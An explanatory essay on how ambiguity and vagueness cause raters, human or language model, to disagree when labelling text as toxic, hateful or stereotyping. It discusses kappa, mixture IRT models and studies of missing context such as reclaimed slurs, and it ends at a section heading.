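# Ambiguity and vagueness as sources of rater disagreement in stereotype, hate-speech and toxicity labelling

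## Two ways a labelling question can lack a single answer

Websites, AI companies and researchers often need to know whether a piece of text is toxic, hateful or stereotyping. They mostly find out through a labelling task, in which a rater reads the text, called the item, and answers a written question such as "Is this comment toxic?" The rater may be a person or a language model, and chooses from a short fixed list of answers, often just yes and no. Developers use the answers to train filters that hide abusive comments and to check whether a chatbot produces abuse.

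Raters who see the same text and the same question often answer differently. Some of this disagreement comes from misread instructions or lapses in attention, but much of it remains even when raters read carefully, because the question as written has no single right answer. The cause may be ambiguity, where the rater has too little information to tell what the text or the question means, or vagueness, where the meaning is clear but nobody has said how bad a comment must be for the label to apply.

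### Why people expect one answer

Most datasets can't show either problem because they keep only one label per item. The conventional procedure is to collect several answers per item and merge them into a single "gold" label, for instance by majority vote (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*). If three raters out of five answer yes, the item goes into the dataset as toxic, and the two noes are lost unless the builder also publishes the raw answers. The gold label is then treated as the truth, so a model that answers no is counted as wrong. Evaluators use the same procedure to check "judge" systems, which are language models that rate the output of other models. People rate a sample, evaluators reduce the ratings to one gold label per item, and the judge's score is how often it matches that label (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025, *Validating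 LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*).

Majority voting is sensible for many questions. If four people say a photograph shows a bicycle and a fifth says it doesn't, the fifth probably made a mistake, and the vote corrects it. But voting doesn't help when a question has two right answers, because the result then depends on which raters the builder happened to recruit.

Builders do usually check how far their raters agree. The plain percentage of matching answers can flatter them, since two raters who both answer no nearly all the time will match on most items whatever they think. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this. Let p_o be the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says yes. Then

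κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two raters read 100 comments, each calls 20 of them toxic, and they agree on 84. Raters who labelled at random at those rates would agree on about 68 (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68). Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway from chance to perfect agreement. A low kappa shows that the raters disagree, but not why.

### Cheeseheads and idiots

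*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) defines task instructions as ambiguous when "they provide insufficient information to identify a unique interpretation" and as vague when they "do not clearly indicate where to draw the line". Either fault can make an item indeterminate, meaning it has more than one correct answer under the task as written.

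Their example is the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" Raters have to decide whether it is derogatory toward a person or a group of people. An American might take "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, a football team from Wisconsin, and answer no. A Dutch rater might know the word as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. Neither has made a mistake, given what they had to go on. (Guerdan and colleagues put both answers into what they call the valid response set, the collection of all answers that are correct on some reasonable interpretation.)

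These two raters disagree about what the writer meant, not about how rude is too rude. If the Dutch rater learned that William owns a season ticket and a foam cheese-wedge hat, she would presumably switch to "no". If the American learned that the writer was sneering at a Dutchman, he would presumably switch to "yes". A panel recruited entirely in Wisconsin might agree almost perfectly on a gold label of "no", which would hide the ambiguity without removing it.

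Raters can disagree about "cheesehead" without any of them feeling unsure, since each may know only one meaning and answer at once. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), a paper on measuring how unclear rules and policies are, notes that writers use the word "ambiguity" inconsistently, and that some distinguish one reader's uncertainty from disagreement between readers.

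Everyone who reads English takes "William is such an idiot!" as a mildly rude way of saying that William is foolish. Raters may still disagree about whether it is toxic. One rater counts any insult as toxic, while another agrees that the sentence is an insult but requires something nastier. They have the same facts and both judge by severity, but they differ in how much of it they require. More information about William would probably not settle the disagreement.

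Khurana and colleagues draw a similar contrast under different names. They call an input ambiguous when information is missing, and "polyphonic" when it is open to several valid perspectives. Their polyphonic example is "I hate boomers", where the meaning is clear but readers disagree over whether boomers are a target of hate speech. This looks like the idiot case, but people who agree on what a sentence means can disagree about its label for reasons other than vagueness. Here the raters may disagree over whether "hate speech" covers age groups at all, which is a question about what the term means, rather than over how much hatred is enough. A sentence can also be both ambiguous and vague. In their example "Wow, they are such a great community", a reader first has to work out whether the praise is sincere and, if it is sarcastic, then judge how serious the slight is.

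### The philosophers' version is narrower

Philosophers and linguists also use the terms "ambiguous" and "vague", and their sense of "vague" carries over to labelling fairly easily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry, a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. The stock example is "tall", since a man of 1.8 metres is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. In labelling, a borderline item is a text to which "toxic" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply.

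The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) entry defines "ambiguous" in a strict sense that is narrower than labelling needs. In this sense, a word or phrase is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning. "Bank", for example, can mean a place for money or the side of a river. "Bat" is ambiguous but not obviously vague, while "is bald" is vague but not obviously ambiguous. Most words are both. "Child" can mean anyone's offspring, at any age, or a young person, and the second meaning has many borderline cases.

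A rater might be shown only the comment "They ruin every street they move into." Under a news story about refugees, it may well be hate speech, but under a video of urban foxes, it is a complaint about foxes. Strictly, this is context sensitivity rather than ambiguity, because no word in the comment has two relevant dictionary meanings. "I am hungry" likewise makes a different claim for each speaker, although "I" has a single meaning. Linguists have good reason to separate the two, because they want to know what words mean. The rater has a more practical problem, because the screen doesn't show enough to choose an interpretation.

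So the labelling sense of ambiguity is wider, because it includes missing facts about who wrote the text, to whom, and about what. According to the abstract for a workshop presentation of *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a task can be ambiguous when the instruction gives too little context to infer the speaker's intent. "Cheesehead" is ambiguous in both the narrower and the wider sense, because the word has two meanings and which one applies depends on facts about William and the writer.

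Missing information does not by itself make a text ambiguous, or every text would be. Paris, El Aoud and Suchanek (2021), in *The Vagueness of Vagueness in Noun Phrases*, point out that "15 adults" is not vague merely because it omits who the adults are. Similarly, omitting the writer's age makes a comment ambiguous only if different ages would lead a reasonable rater to different interpretations. Nor does a word with two meanings create ambiguity where only one of them makes sense, as with "bank" in "she paid the cheque into the bank".

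### An unclear text or an unclear label

In the examples about cheese and foxes, the item was unclear, but the label can be unclear too. Khurana and colleagues give an example from a task where raters mark each name in a text as a location or an organisation. The text begins "Berlin decided…", and everyone understands that the German government decided something. But raters don't know which label they are supposed to use when a city's name stands for a government. One marks "Berlin" as a location and another marks it as an organisation because the guidelines are unclear.

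Researchers often sort disagreement by source using the Triangle of Reference, which Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty published in 2015. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), which applies it to judging whether one sentence follows from another, lists three sources: the input text, the guidelines, and the raters' own background or understanding of the task. Ambiguity of the item belongs to the text and ambiguity of the label to the guidelines. The raters' background fits less neatly as a separate source, because it often causes disagreement through the other two. For example, being Dutch explains why a rater reaches the hostile reading of "Cheesehead", but the sentence must already allow that reading.

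An ambiguous label can affect every item in the dataset, while an ambiguous item affects only itself.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) observe in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that "harmful" could mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, among other things. Suppose raters are asked whether "Don't hire Dana, she walked out on her last two jobs" is harmful. The answer is no if the question is about physical harm, but pretty clearly yes if it is about reputational harm. Raters who are given only the word "harmful" must guess which kind is meant, and two who guess differently will disagree even though both fully understand the item.

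Suppose the builder notices this ambiguity and removes it by rewriting the question to ask about emotional harm. Raters may still disagree, because some will count the sting of a remark like this as harm, while others will count only real distress. Gur-Arieh and colleagues make the general point that even when one conception of harm is fixed, its application is still vague. A label can therefore be both ambiguous and vague, as "harmful" is.

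They find the two so entangled that they use "ambiguity" for both and don't separate them for most of their argument. That seems fine for a paper on what gets lost when a model settles the meaning of a contested word, but someone repairing a dataset needs the distinction because one repair can't substitute for the other. Explaining which harm the question is about leaves the cut-off as unclear as before, and a careful five-point severity scale does little for raters who are scoring different harms.

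### The disputed middle

Raters often differ in ways that are harder to notice than a difference over kinds of harm, which at least have names. Suppose two people label comments as toxic, one going by what the writer was trying to do and the other by how much the comment would hurt its target. Both would probably deny that "toxic" has two meanings, but they are using different criteria. A criterion is the feature a rater goes by when applying a label, and a cut-off is how much of that feature the rater requires. Disagreement over cut-offs is vagueness on any account, but it is less clear what to call disagreement over criteria.

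The literature is split over what to call disagreement about which criteria decide whether a word applies. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, call it ambiguity. In their terms, two judges of baldness disagree because of ambiguity if one counts hairs and the other looks at how they are spread over the scalp, and because of vagueness if both count hairs but require different numbers. Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, call disagreement over criteria "criterial vagueness" and disagreement over cut-offs "degree vagueness".

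Other writers mostly agree with Verheyen's later view. In the encyclopedia article *Vagueness*, Égré (2026) holds that vagueness concerns the choice and weighing of features as well as the setting of a threshold. Paris and colleagues use the term "subjective vagueness" for words like "beauty", which apply by degree but where people don't agree on how to measure the degree. The workshop abstract of *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* describes a task as vague when a high-level concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined, which would include unclear criteria as well as unclear cut-offs, but the full paper mentions only cut-offs.

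The best argument for calling it vagueness is that the competing criteria are so close together. Égré treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the possible readings are close to each other, like "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm". The two meanings of "bat", by contrast, are unrelated. The criteria people use for ordinary categories are more like the height example. People also shift from one criterion to another, which they don't do with the two meanings of "bat". Verheyen and colleagues had 60 students sort the same candidates into the same six categories twice, about a month apart, and 73% of the students appeared to have changed criteria for at least one category. That figure is probably high for categories in general, because the experimenters had picked categories already known to divide people.

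However, people's answers can show whether they are using different criteria or only different cut-offs. Verheyen and Storms asked 250 psychology students which of 24 candidates belonged to each of eight everyday categories. They fitted a statistical model that could split the students into groups, each with its own ranking of the candidates from most to least likely member. For fruits, vegetables and furniture, one group was enough, because the students shared a ranking and differed only in where they set their cut-off. Fish, insects, tools, sports and sciences needed two or three groups. For sports, the students split 51% to 49%, and one group ranked darts above hiking while the other did the reverse. Different cut-offs alone cannot explain this. If everyone goes by physical effort, then apart from the odd slip, anyone who accepts darts must also accept hiking, however lax or strict they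 are. If some people accept darts but not hiking and others accept hiking but not darts, there must be two criteria.

Ambiguity and vagueness also differ in how a speaker can resolve them, and this difference seems to matter more to someone writing labelling questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness observes that a speaker can clear up an ambiguous word by saying which meaning they intended, without stretching ordinary usage, but can't settle a borderline case this way. No one can make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it; they would be laying down a rule for some special purpose. A question writer who tells raters to judge toxicity by the intent behind a text seems to be clearing up an ambiguity, by choosing among considerations that the word already invites, while one who announces that toxicity starts at four on a seven-point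 scale is laying down a rule.

From here on, differences in raters' criteria count as ambiguity of the label, and "vagueness" means only an unsettled cut-off on a criterion that raters share. Readers who prefer to call differences in criteria "criterial vagueness" can substitute that term without changing the meaning.

The boundary is still not perfectly sharp. A rater may weigh intent and severity together, and the weights can vary smoothly from one person to the next. Verheyen and Storms acknowledge that their method tends to impose separate groups on what may be a continuous spread. Paris and colleagues ran into a similar problem while sorting 2,457 noun phrases from Wikipedia by type of vagueness. Their two annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.906, but differed on phrases such as "royal power" and "public interest". One thought there was a common scale for measuring such things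 and only the threshold was missing, while the other thought there was no agreed scale.

### A first test

When raters disagree on an item, a dataset builder can first ask whether another fact would settle the answer, or only a decision about where the label's boundary lies.

The idea has a close relative in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a boy whom nobody can classify as obese or not just by looking at him. His mother can weigh him, measure him and work out his body mass index, and that may well resolve it. He was borderline only relative to a glance. If he remained unclassifiable after every possible inquiry he would be an absolute borderline case, and the trouble would then seem to lie in the concept of obesity and not in anyone's ignorance of the boy. (Whether such cases have a hidden right answer anyway is a long-running dispute.)

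"Cheesehead" is like the example of the boy on the scales, because knowing who William is and who was speaking settles the answer. That probably isn't true of "William is such an idiot!" If the writer is William's oldest friend, the remark becomes milder, and a few raters who had said yes may change their minds. The test therefore has to assume all the facts one could reasonably get, not just one more. But even if raters knew about the whole friendship, the tone of voice and William's reaction, some may still disagree over whether such a mild insult is enough to warrant the label, and more facts wouldn't settle that.

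When a label is ambiguous, the missing fact is about the question, not the text. Researching Dana's career won't show whether "harmful" was supposed to cover reputations, so the person to ask is whoever wrote the question. If she meant to include reputational harm all along, there is a fact about what she meant, and telling the raters may be all the item needs. If she never thought about it, she has to choose a kind of harm now, and she may still have to say how much of it is enough.

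## How each one produces split ratings

Suppose four raters judge toxicity by how much a comment would hurt its target, and they rank four comments in the same order from mildest to harshest. They differ only in how much hurt they require before calling a comment toxic. Ana requires something close to a threat, while Dev counts any unkind remark.

| Rater | "That's a silly question" | "You're useless at this" | "You pathetic idiot" | "I hope you die" |
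|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | no | no | no | yes |
| Ben | no | no | yes | yes |
| Chloe | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Dev | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Three of the four comments have split ratings, although the raters agree on which comments are worse than others. When vagueness splits a panel, the raters' toxic labels are nested. Here, Ben gives the label to every comment that Ana does, and Chloe gives it to every comment that Ben does.

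Psychologists call this a Guttman pattern. When items are ordered from the fewest yeses to the most, each person's answers form a run of noes followed by a run of yeses, and people differ only in where they switch. If we know that Ben said yes twice, we also know which two comments he said yes to. With four comments, only five of the 16 possible sets of answers fit the pattern, and with 24 comments, only 25 of nearly 17 million do. Raters who didn't share a ranking would be very unlikely to produce it by chance.

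Cut-offs can depend on who the rater is. Verheyen and colleagues cite findings that tall people set a higher cut-off than short people do for calling someone else tall, and that more educated people apply everyday categories more strictly.

### Two rankings

Verheyen, Voorspoels and Storms (2015), in *Inferring choice criteria with mixture IRT models*, use the example of choosing what to save from a burning house. Two people may both want to limit their financial loss, but one rescues anything worth at least $500 and the other only things worth at least $1,000. Given the same possessions, the first person would save everything the second would. Someone who wants to save souvenirs will carry out a treasured stuffed animal and leave the television, a choice that no price cut-off would produce.

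Toxicity ratings can work the same way. Take two invented comments:

- X: "Bless you for trying, dear. Thinking isn't for everyone."
- Y: "Happy birthday, you ugly old bastard!"

Of 100 raters, 40 call comment X toxic and 60 call comment Y toxic. One possible explanation is that all 100 judge toxicity by how rude the wording is, and all find Y ruder than X, but they differ in how much rudeness they require. Forty require no more than X contains, so they call both comments toxic. Twenty require more than X contains but no more than Y does, so they call only Y toxic. The other 40 require more than either comment contains, so they call neither toxic.

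The raters may instead be using two criteria. Forty judge the writer's intent, so they say yes to X, a sneer, and no to Y, a joke between friends. The other 60 judge the wording, and they say yes to Y and no to X because only Y is rude enough for them.

| Raters who say yes to | One criterion, different cut-offs | Two criteria |
|---|---|---|
| both comments | 40 | 0 |
| X only | 0 | 40 |
| Y only | 20 | 60 |
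| neither comment | 40 | 0 |
| **Total for X** | **40** | **40** |
| **Total for Y** | **60** | **60** |

The totals are the same in both cases, so anything a builder calculates from them is also the same. A majority vote labels X "not toxic" and Y "toxic". The version of kappa for large panels, which uses only the number of yeses and noes on each comment, is about 0.03. The two explanations differ only in the joint pattern, meaning how each rater answered the two comments together. If the raters share a ranking and differ in cut-off, nobody labels X toxic and Y not toxic, but 40 people do if they are using two criteria.

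Real raters also make mistakes. If each rater in the first column gave the wrong answer 5% of the time, about four of the 100 would say yes to X only. A few such answers are therefore no evidence of a second criterion, but 40 would be hard to explain as carelessness.

A pair of comments can also look nested even when raters use different criteria. If Y had been "I hope you die, you ugly old bastard", the raters who go by intent and the raters who go by wording would all have said yes to it. A difference in criteria affects the ratings only where the criteria give different answers, so a builder could look at many pairs without seeing any sign of it.

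Few builders can afford 100 raters per comment. In a simulation, *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) gives each of 100 raters a personal threshold for a yes-or-no label and has three of them vote on each item. Three raters drawn at random from the invented panel would call X toxic about 35% of the time. If the same three also judged Y, differences in cut-off could never make X "toxic" and Y "not toxic", because anyone who calls X toxic also calls Y toxic. If raters were using two different criteria, about 35% of these groups of three would produce that result. But if a different three raters judged each comment, it would happen about 12% of the time under either explanation. The labels can therefore help distinguish the two explanations only when the same people have labelled both comments.

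Sorting raters by how often they agree also doesn't reveal whether they are using different criteria. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a method that clusters raters in this way, so that a model can learn each cluster's labels separately. In the first column of the table, the 40 lax raters and the 40 strict ones disagree about both comments. A method based on agreement would treat them as complete opposites, even though they rank the comments identically and might describe toxicity in the same words. This limitation may not matter to someone who only wants to predict labels.

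### The mixture model

The model that Verheyen and Storms used keeps the two kinds of difference apart and leaves room for slips. It makes the chance that a particular rater says yes to a particular item

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β − θ)))

The item's position, β, is the degree to which it satisfies the criterion, and the rater's cut-off, θ, is the degree the rater requires to answer yes. Both are on the same scale, so β − θ is how far the item is above the cut-off, or below it if negative. The steepness, α, sets how sharply the answer changes from no to yes around the cut-off.

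An item exactly at a rater's cut-off has a 50% chance of a yes. If α is 1, an item one unit above the cut-off has a 73% chance, an item two units above has 88%, and an item one unit below has 27%. These chances form an S-shaped curve when plotted against β − θ. If α is 4, an item one unit above the cut-off has a 98% chance, and the answers come close to a perfect Guttman pattern. If α is near zero, every item has close to a 50% chance of a yes.

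Each rater has a personal θ, but everyone in a group shares the same list of β's, one for each item. A model with a single group therefore describes pure vagueness. If there are two groups, each has its own list of β's and its own α, so an item can be high in one group's ranking and low in the other's. The name "mixture model" comes from treating the raters as a mixture of such groups. The researcher doesn't have to know the criteria or who uses which, because a computer program estimates the positions, the cut-offs and each person's group from the yes-or-no answers alone.

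A model with more groups nearly always fits the data better because it has more numbers to adjust. Verheyen and Storms therefore compared versions with one to five groups on the Bayesian Information Criterion, a score that falls as fit improves and rises with complexity, so lower is better. For sports, the score was 3,531 with one group, 3,290 with two and 3,413 with three, so they chose two. For fruits, it rose from 3,304 with one group to 3,464 with two, so they kept one. Each extra group adds 24 item positions to the model, so a separate group for a few eccentric students would not lower the score. The smallest group in the study had 52 members.

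### Sports and fish

The students' near-even split over sports illustrates the formula. Hiking had a position of −1.25 in one group and 0.45 in the other, while darts had 0.38 in the first and −0.95 in the second. If α is 1, a rater whose cut-off is 0 would have a 22% chance of calling hiking a sport in the first group and a 61% chance in the second. For darts, the chances would be 59% and 28%.

If the rater in the first group is stricter, with a cut-off of 1, the chances fall to 10% for hiking and 35% for darts. Darts still has the higher chance, and it would at any cut-off.

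The two groups were more alike than the example suggests. Their item positions for sports had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match up to a change of scale. They disagreed most clearly over chess, billiards, hiking and darts. On such items the one-group model predicted a share of yeses between the two groups' real shares, so it described neither group. Someone who compared only the overall rankings would probably have concluded that the students meant the same thing by "sport", which was nearly right for most of the 24 items.

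The model doesn't identify the criteria, so Verheyen and Storms had to work them out afterwards. Students listed attributes that matter for each category, and five others judged which attributes each candidate had. Verheyen and Storms then checked which attributes went with a high position in each group's ranking. Physical activity was the main criterion in both sports groups. In one group nothing else had a clear effect, while the other also favoured activities that have rules and that people do indoors or individually, all of which helps darts but not hiking.

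The students split less evenly over fish, 79% to 21%. The larger group thought whales were more likely than oysters to be fish, and the smaller group thought the opposite. Verheyen and colleagues later suggested that people can think of fish in a zoological sense or as seafood. A majority vote on oysters would mostly reflect which sense was more common among the students.

### Groups known in advance

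Sometimes a researcher chooses a division of raters in advance, such as age or country, and tests whether it matters. Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms (2019), in *Age-Related Degree and Criteria Differences in Semantic Categorization*, surveyed 1,868 adults in Dutch-speaking Flanders on the same eight categories. They compared people under 62 with those aged 62 or over, using a related model that has a single steepness for everyone. For each item, they tested whether younger and older people who were equally strict overall had different chances of saying yes.

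Both kinds of difference appeared, sometimes in the same category. Among women matched for education, the older ones had a lower cut-off for fish and generally said yes more often, but the younger ones were more likely to say yes to jellyfish and plankton. The older women's lower cut-off could not have caused that, because it should have made them more likely to say yes to every item.

Across the samples, about three of the 24 items in each category behaved differently for the two age groups. In simulations that assigned people to groups at random, the figure was 0.02. The age groups' rankings were otherwise almost identical, with correlations above 0.99. A difference between groups of raters can therefore affect only a few items.

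Raters who rank items differently may still share a criterion. Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms point out that two groups might agree on how much effort a profession has to involve but disagree about how much effort it takes to test video games. They count this as a difference in criteria because it changes the item's position and not the cut-off, even though both groups have the same idea of what "profession" means. Similarly, two raters who both judge comments by how much they hurt may disagree about how much "boomer" hurts a sixty-year-old. If raters rank two comments in opposite orders too often for slips to explain, their cut-offs can't be the only difference. They may be using different criteria, or they may disagree about how far each comment meets the same one.

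### Raters who disagree with themselves

A rater's criterion and cut-off can also change from one occasion to the next. When Verheyen and colleagues questioned students twice, the students changed 16% of their answers for ordinary categories such as fish and 19% for purpose-made ones such as things to rescue from a burning house. Only eight of the 132 items received the same answer both times from everybody, and these were obvious members such as goldfish and hammers.

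Psychologists had mostly attributed such changes to shifting cut-offs. To test this, Verheyen and colleagues treated each student's two sittings as if they came from different people and checked whether the mixture model placed both in the same group. The 73% of students who appeared to have changed criteria are those whose group changed at least once. The model usually placed these students firmly in one group the first time and just as firmly in the other the second time, so most of the changes did not come from borderline assignments.

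The 73% figure makes changes look more common than they were, because each student had six categories in which to change. The paper's counts add up to 67 changes out of a possible 360, or about 19%. If every student had a 19% chance of changing in each category, about 70% would change at least once. For sports, 59 of the 60 students contradicted themselves on at least one item, but only 14 moved to the other group. The other 45 presumably shifted their cut-off a little or wavered over items near it. People do change criteria, but most of their inconsistency seems to come from these smaller variations.

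A small case from text labelling looks more like a moving cut-off. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two people label examples of antithesis in research papers on language technology, and one of the labels was "annoying". When 80 examples came up a second time without warning, one annotator repeated the original label on 61 and the other on 67. Among examples from 2026 papers, the second annotator labelled 5.6% annoying in one batch and 10.0% in the next, which was done on different days. The rate was flat within each batch. A lower cut-off would explain the sudden rise, but a new criterion could too, and the overall rate can't show which it was.

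The mix of items a rater sees can also move their cut-off. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous blood cells, notes that observers usually become stricter about what they count when targets are rare, but that some experiments have found the reverse. The direction can depend on whether observers learn after each answer if they were right. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports one experiment that found the reverse. As symptoms became rarer, participants began to count symptoms they had previously excluded, though the effects were small. A rater who reads mostly harmless comments might therefore finish with a different cut-off from one who reads mostly abuse, but it is hard to predict which would be stricter.

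Lasting differences between raters are easier to see once we know how inconsistent each rater is. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) therefore measures persistent disagreement by how much more often raters contradict each other than themselves.

Changes of criterion are a particular problem for the mixture model, because it assumes that a person applies the same considerations to every item on a list. Verheyen and Storms think this reasonable for a short list, but a labelling job may involve hundreds of comments. In the example of the sneer (X) and the birthday greeting (Y), suppose that each rater picks a criterion separately for each comment, going by intent 40% of the time and by wording 60% of the time. On average, 24 of the 100 raters would say yes to both comments, 16 to X only, 36 to Y only and 24 to neither. The totals are still 40 for X and 60 for Y. Raters who paid no attention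 and answered yes at random at those rates would produce the same numbers, so there are no groups for the model to find, even though the raters are using two criteria.

### From sports to toxicity

None of the students or survey participants judged toxic comments. For hate speech, *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) estimates how severe each human rater is, and *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the same kind of measurement to language models, but measuring severity addresses differences in cut-offs, not competing criteria. Whether "toxic" has one ranking, like "fruit", or two, like "sport", therefore has to be checked in each dataset. It would be surprising if "toxic" came closer to a single ranking than "sport" does, since intent, wording and hurt all seem to be reasonable criteria.

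Checking takes a lot of raters. Sen and Cohen (2022) simulated between 100 and 5,000 respondents in *The Impact of Sample Size and Various Other Factors on Estimation*, and found that mixture models of this family needed more than 2,000 to give stable results, and even more when there were more groups. Verheyen and Storms had 250. Their groups reappeared when the later study added 120 new sets of answers, with correlations above 0.95 between the old and new item positions. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is a weak test because the original 250 sets still made up two thirds of the data.

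The model can also produce groups that aren't there. Alexeev, Templin and Cohen (2011), in *Spurious Latent Classes in the Mixture Rasch Model*, simulated answers from a single group of people to items that varied in steepness, meaning that some separated high scorers from low scorers more sharply than others. They then fitted a mixture model that assumes equal steepness for all items, and had to include more than one group to account for the answers. Verheyen and Storms let steepness differ between groups but not between items, so their model may be open to the same error. Comments probably do differ in steepness. An insult in plain English may divide lax raters from strict ones cleanly, while a garbled or half-finished comment gets mixed answers from both. A second group is more believable if someone can identify the criterion its members use, as Verheyen and Storms could for darts.

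Even with plenty of raters, the mixture model is unsuited to an ambiguity that affects a single item. Dutch and American raters might split sharply over "William is such a Cheesehead!" and agree about every other comment in the dataset. One sentence does not justify adding a second group, which would need its own position for every item. The one-group model would instead give "Cheesehead" a middling position, making it look like a borderline insult even though no rater had found it borderline. The test that Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms used on age groups could identify the sentence if the dataset's builder had recorded where the raters came from. It would show that equally strict Dutch and American raters answer this item differently, but someone would still have to find out what "Cheesehead" means.

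## Missing context in hate-speech and toxicity items

A rater who sees a comment on its own usually can't tell who wrote it, what tone they meant, or what they were replying to. As with "Cheesehead", any of these facts can change the correct label. The table gives a mild example for each of six kinds of missing information. The coworker, disinfectant and film examples come from published research, and the other three are invented.

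| Missing information | Comment | Harmless reading (label: no) | Hostile reading (label: yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking | "Dear GOD I wish I had another queer coworker" | A queer employee would like some company | A straight employee is being snide about a colleague |
| Tone | "Drink disinfectant… the President swears by it!" | A joke at the president's expense | Advice that could hurt someone |
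| Whether the words are quoted | "Nobody wants you here" | The writer is repeating what a neighbour shouted | The writer is telling the reader to leave |
| Dialect | "You a fool for this one" | Amused praise in African American English | An insult |
| The preceding conversation | "Keep the hell out" | The answer to a question about a film title | An order to go away |
| Regional word sense | "Popping out for a fag" | A British smoker wants a cigarette | The writer is using an American slur for a gay man |

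Raters who are given no context often imagine some. One research team told its raters to think about the context in which a tweet might appear. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) warns that this could make the task more subjective, presumably because raters who imagine different contexts can interpret the same tweet differently.

In experiments, giving raters the real context of contested comments changes many of the labels, but raters who have the context agree with each other only slightly more than raters who don't.

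### Who is speaking

Some groups have reclaimed slurs used against them, and their members now use these words with each other to show pride or friendship. Khurana and colleagues give reclaimed slurs as an example of ambiguous input, because whether such a post is hate speech depends on who wrote it.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured how much judgments of harm depend on whether the author belongs to the group that a slur refers to. They took 109 tweets by users who list non-binary pronouns and made new versions of each with different slurs. Six transgender or non-binary raters shared the work of judging whether the posts were harmful. Each post was judged once as if its author belonged to the group and once as if the author didn't. The raters called 15.5% of the posts harmful in the first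 case and 82.4% in the second.

The instructions probably account for some of this gap. Dorn and colleagues gave the raters eleven conditions that make a post harmful, nine of which applied only when the author was an outsider. The experiment shows that raters can apply a rule based on the author's identity, but it is weaker evidence of how much identity would matter to raters without such a rule.

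Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 raters from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities whether they would want a moderation system to report certain posts as hate speech. Each rater read 100 posts containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed, and answered once for an author inside the group and once for an author outside it.

Agreement was low for both insiders' and outsiders' posts. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.18 for insiders' posts and 0.15 for outsiders'. Alpha can be this low even when most raters give the same answer to nearly every item, so the raters may not have been evenly split. Chance and colleagues didn't ask the reporting question with the author left unspecified, so we can't tell from their figures whether knowing the author's group helped, only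 that it didn't bring the raters close to agreement.

The author's identity was only one of several missing facts. Two raters gave opposite answers about how a slur was used in a joke about wanting "a lemonade moment", because one took the phrase as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Interviews with seven of the raters suggested that personal history with a word also affects how people judge it, which more information about the author would not change.

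The speaker's dialect is also part of the context. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told it was probably in African American English. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) cites the same work for the point that raters of different ethnicities may judge a dialect differently. Telling raters about the dialect gives them a reason to doubt their first reading, but it doesn't explain the idiom, so someone who has never heard "you a fool for this one" used as praise would still have to guess.

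### Which sense of the word

Some of the posts that Chance and colleagues gave raters used an anti-gay slur in its British and Australian sense of "cigarette", and at least one used the b-word for an actual dog. These posts are easy to label once a rater knows where the writer lives or what the post is about.

HateWiC, a dataset Hoeken and colleagues published in 2024, covers this kind of problem more widely. It has about 4,000 sentences, each containing a word with at least one offensive sense. For each sentence, three raters from a pool of 48 judged whether the word's meaning was hateful, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.45.

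Hoeken, Alaçam and colleagues (2025), in *Not Just Who or What*, re-examined the dataset for sources of disagreement. One sentence reads "Miss Manvers thrust aside a garnished plate and attacked her napoleon." The napoleon is a pastry, but one rater called the word hateful, perhaps because she thought Miss Manvers had attacked a person. Raters also split over "He is the napoleon of crime, Watson", where the sense is clear. Hoeken and colleagues suggest that these raters differ in how readily they call anything hateful. If so, the disagreement over the first sentence comes from ambiguity, while the disagreement over the second is closer to vagueness.

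Hoeken and colleagues then tested which features of the sentences and the raters were associated with disagreeing with the majority. They measured association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.06 for sentence length, 0.07 for the aspect of a person that the word picks out (such as ethnicity or profession), 0.14 for the individual rater, and 0.29 for the combination of rater and aspect. They conclude that disagreement depends mostly on who is interpreting what, and much less on either alone.

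The conclusion is plausible, but the Cramér's V of 0.29 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because V tends to rise with the number of categories, even in random data. With 13 aspects and 48 raters there are up to 624 combinations, and in a dataset of about 12,000 answers, chance alone could produce a V of about 0.23. The weak result for sentence length also gives slight reason to doubt that longer excerpts would settle such items, although extra words help only if they are relevant to the meaning.

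### Quoting and answering back

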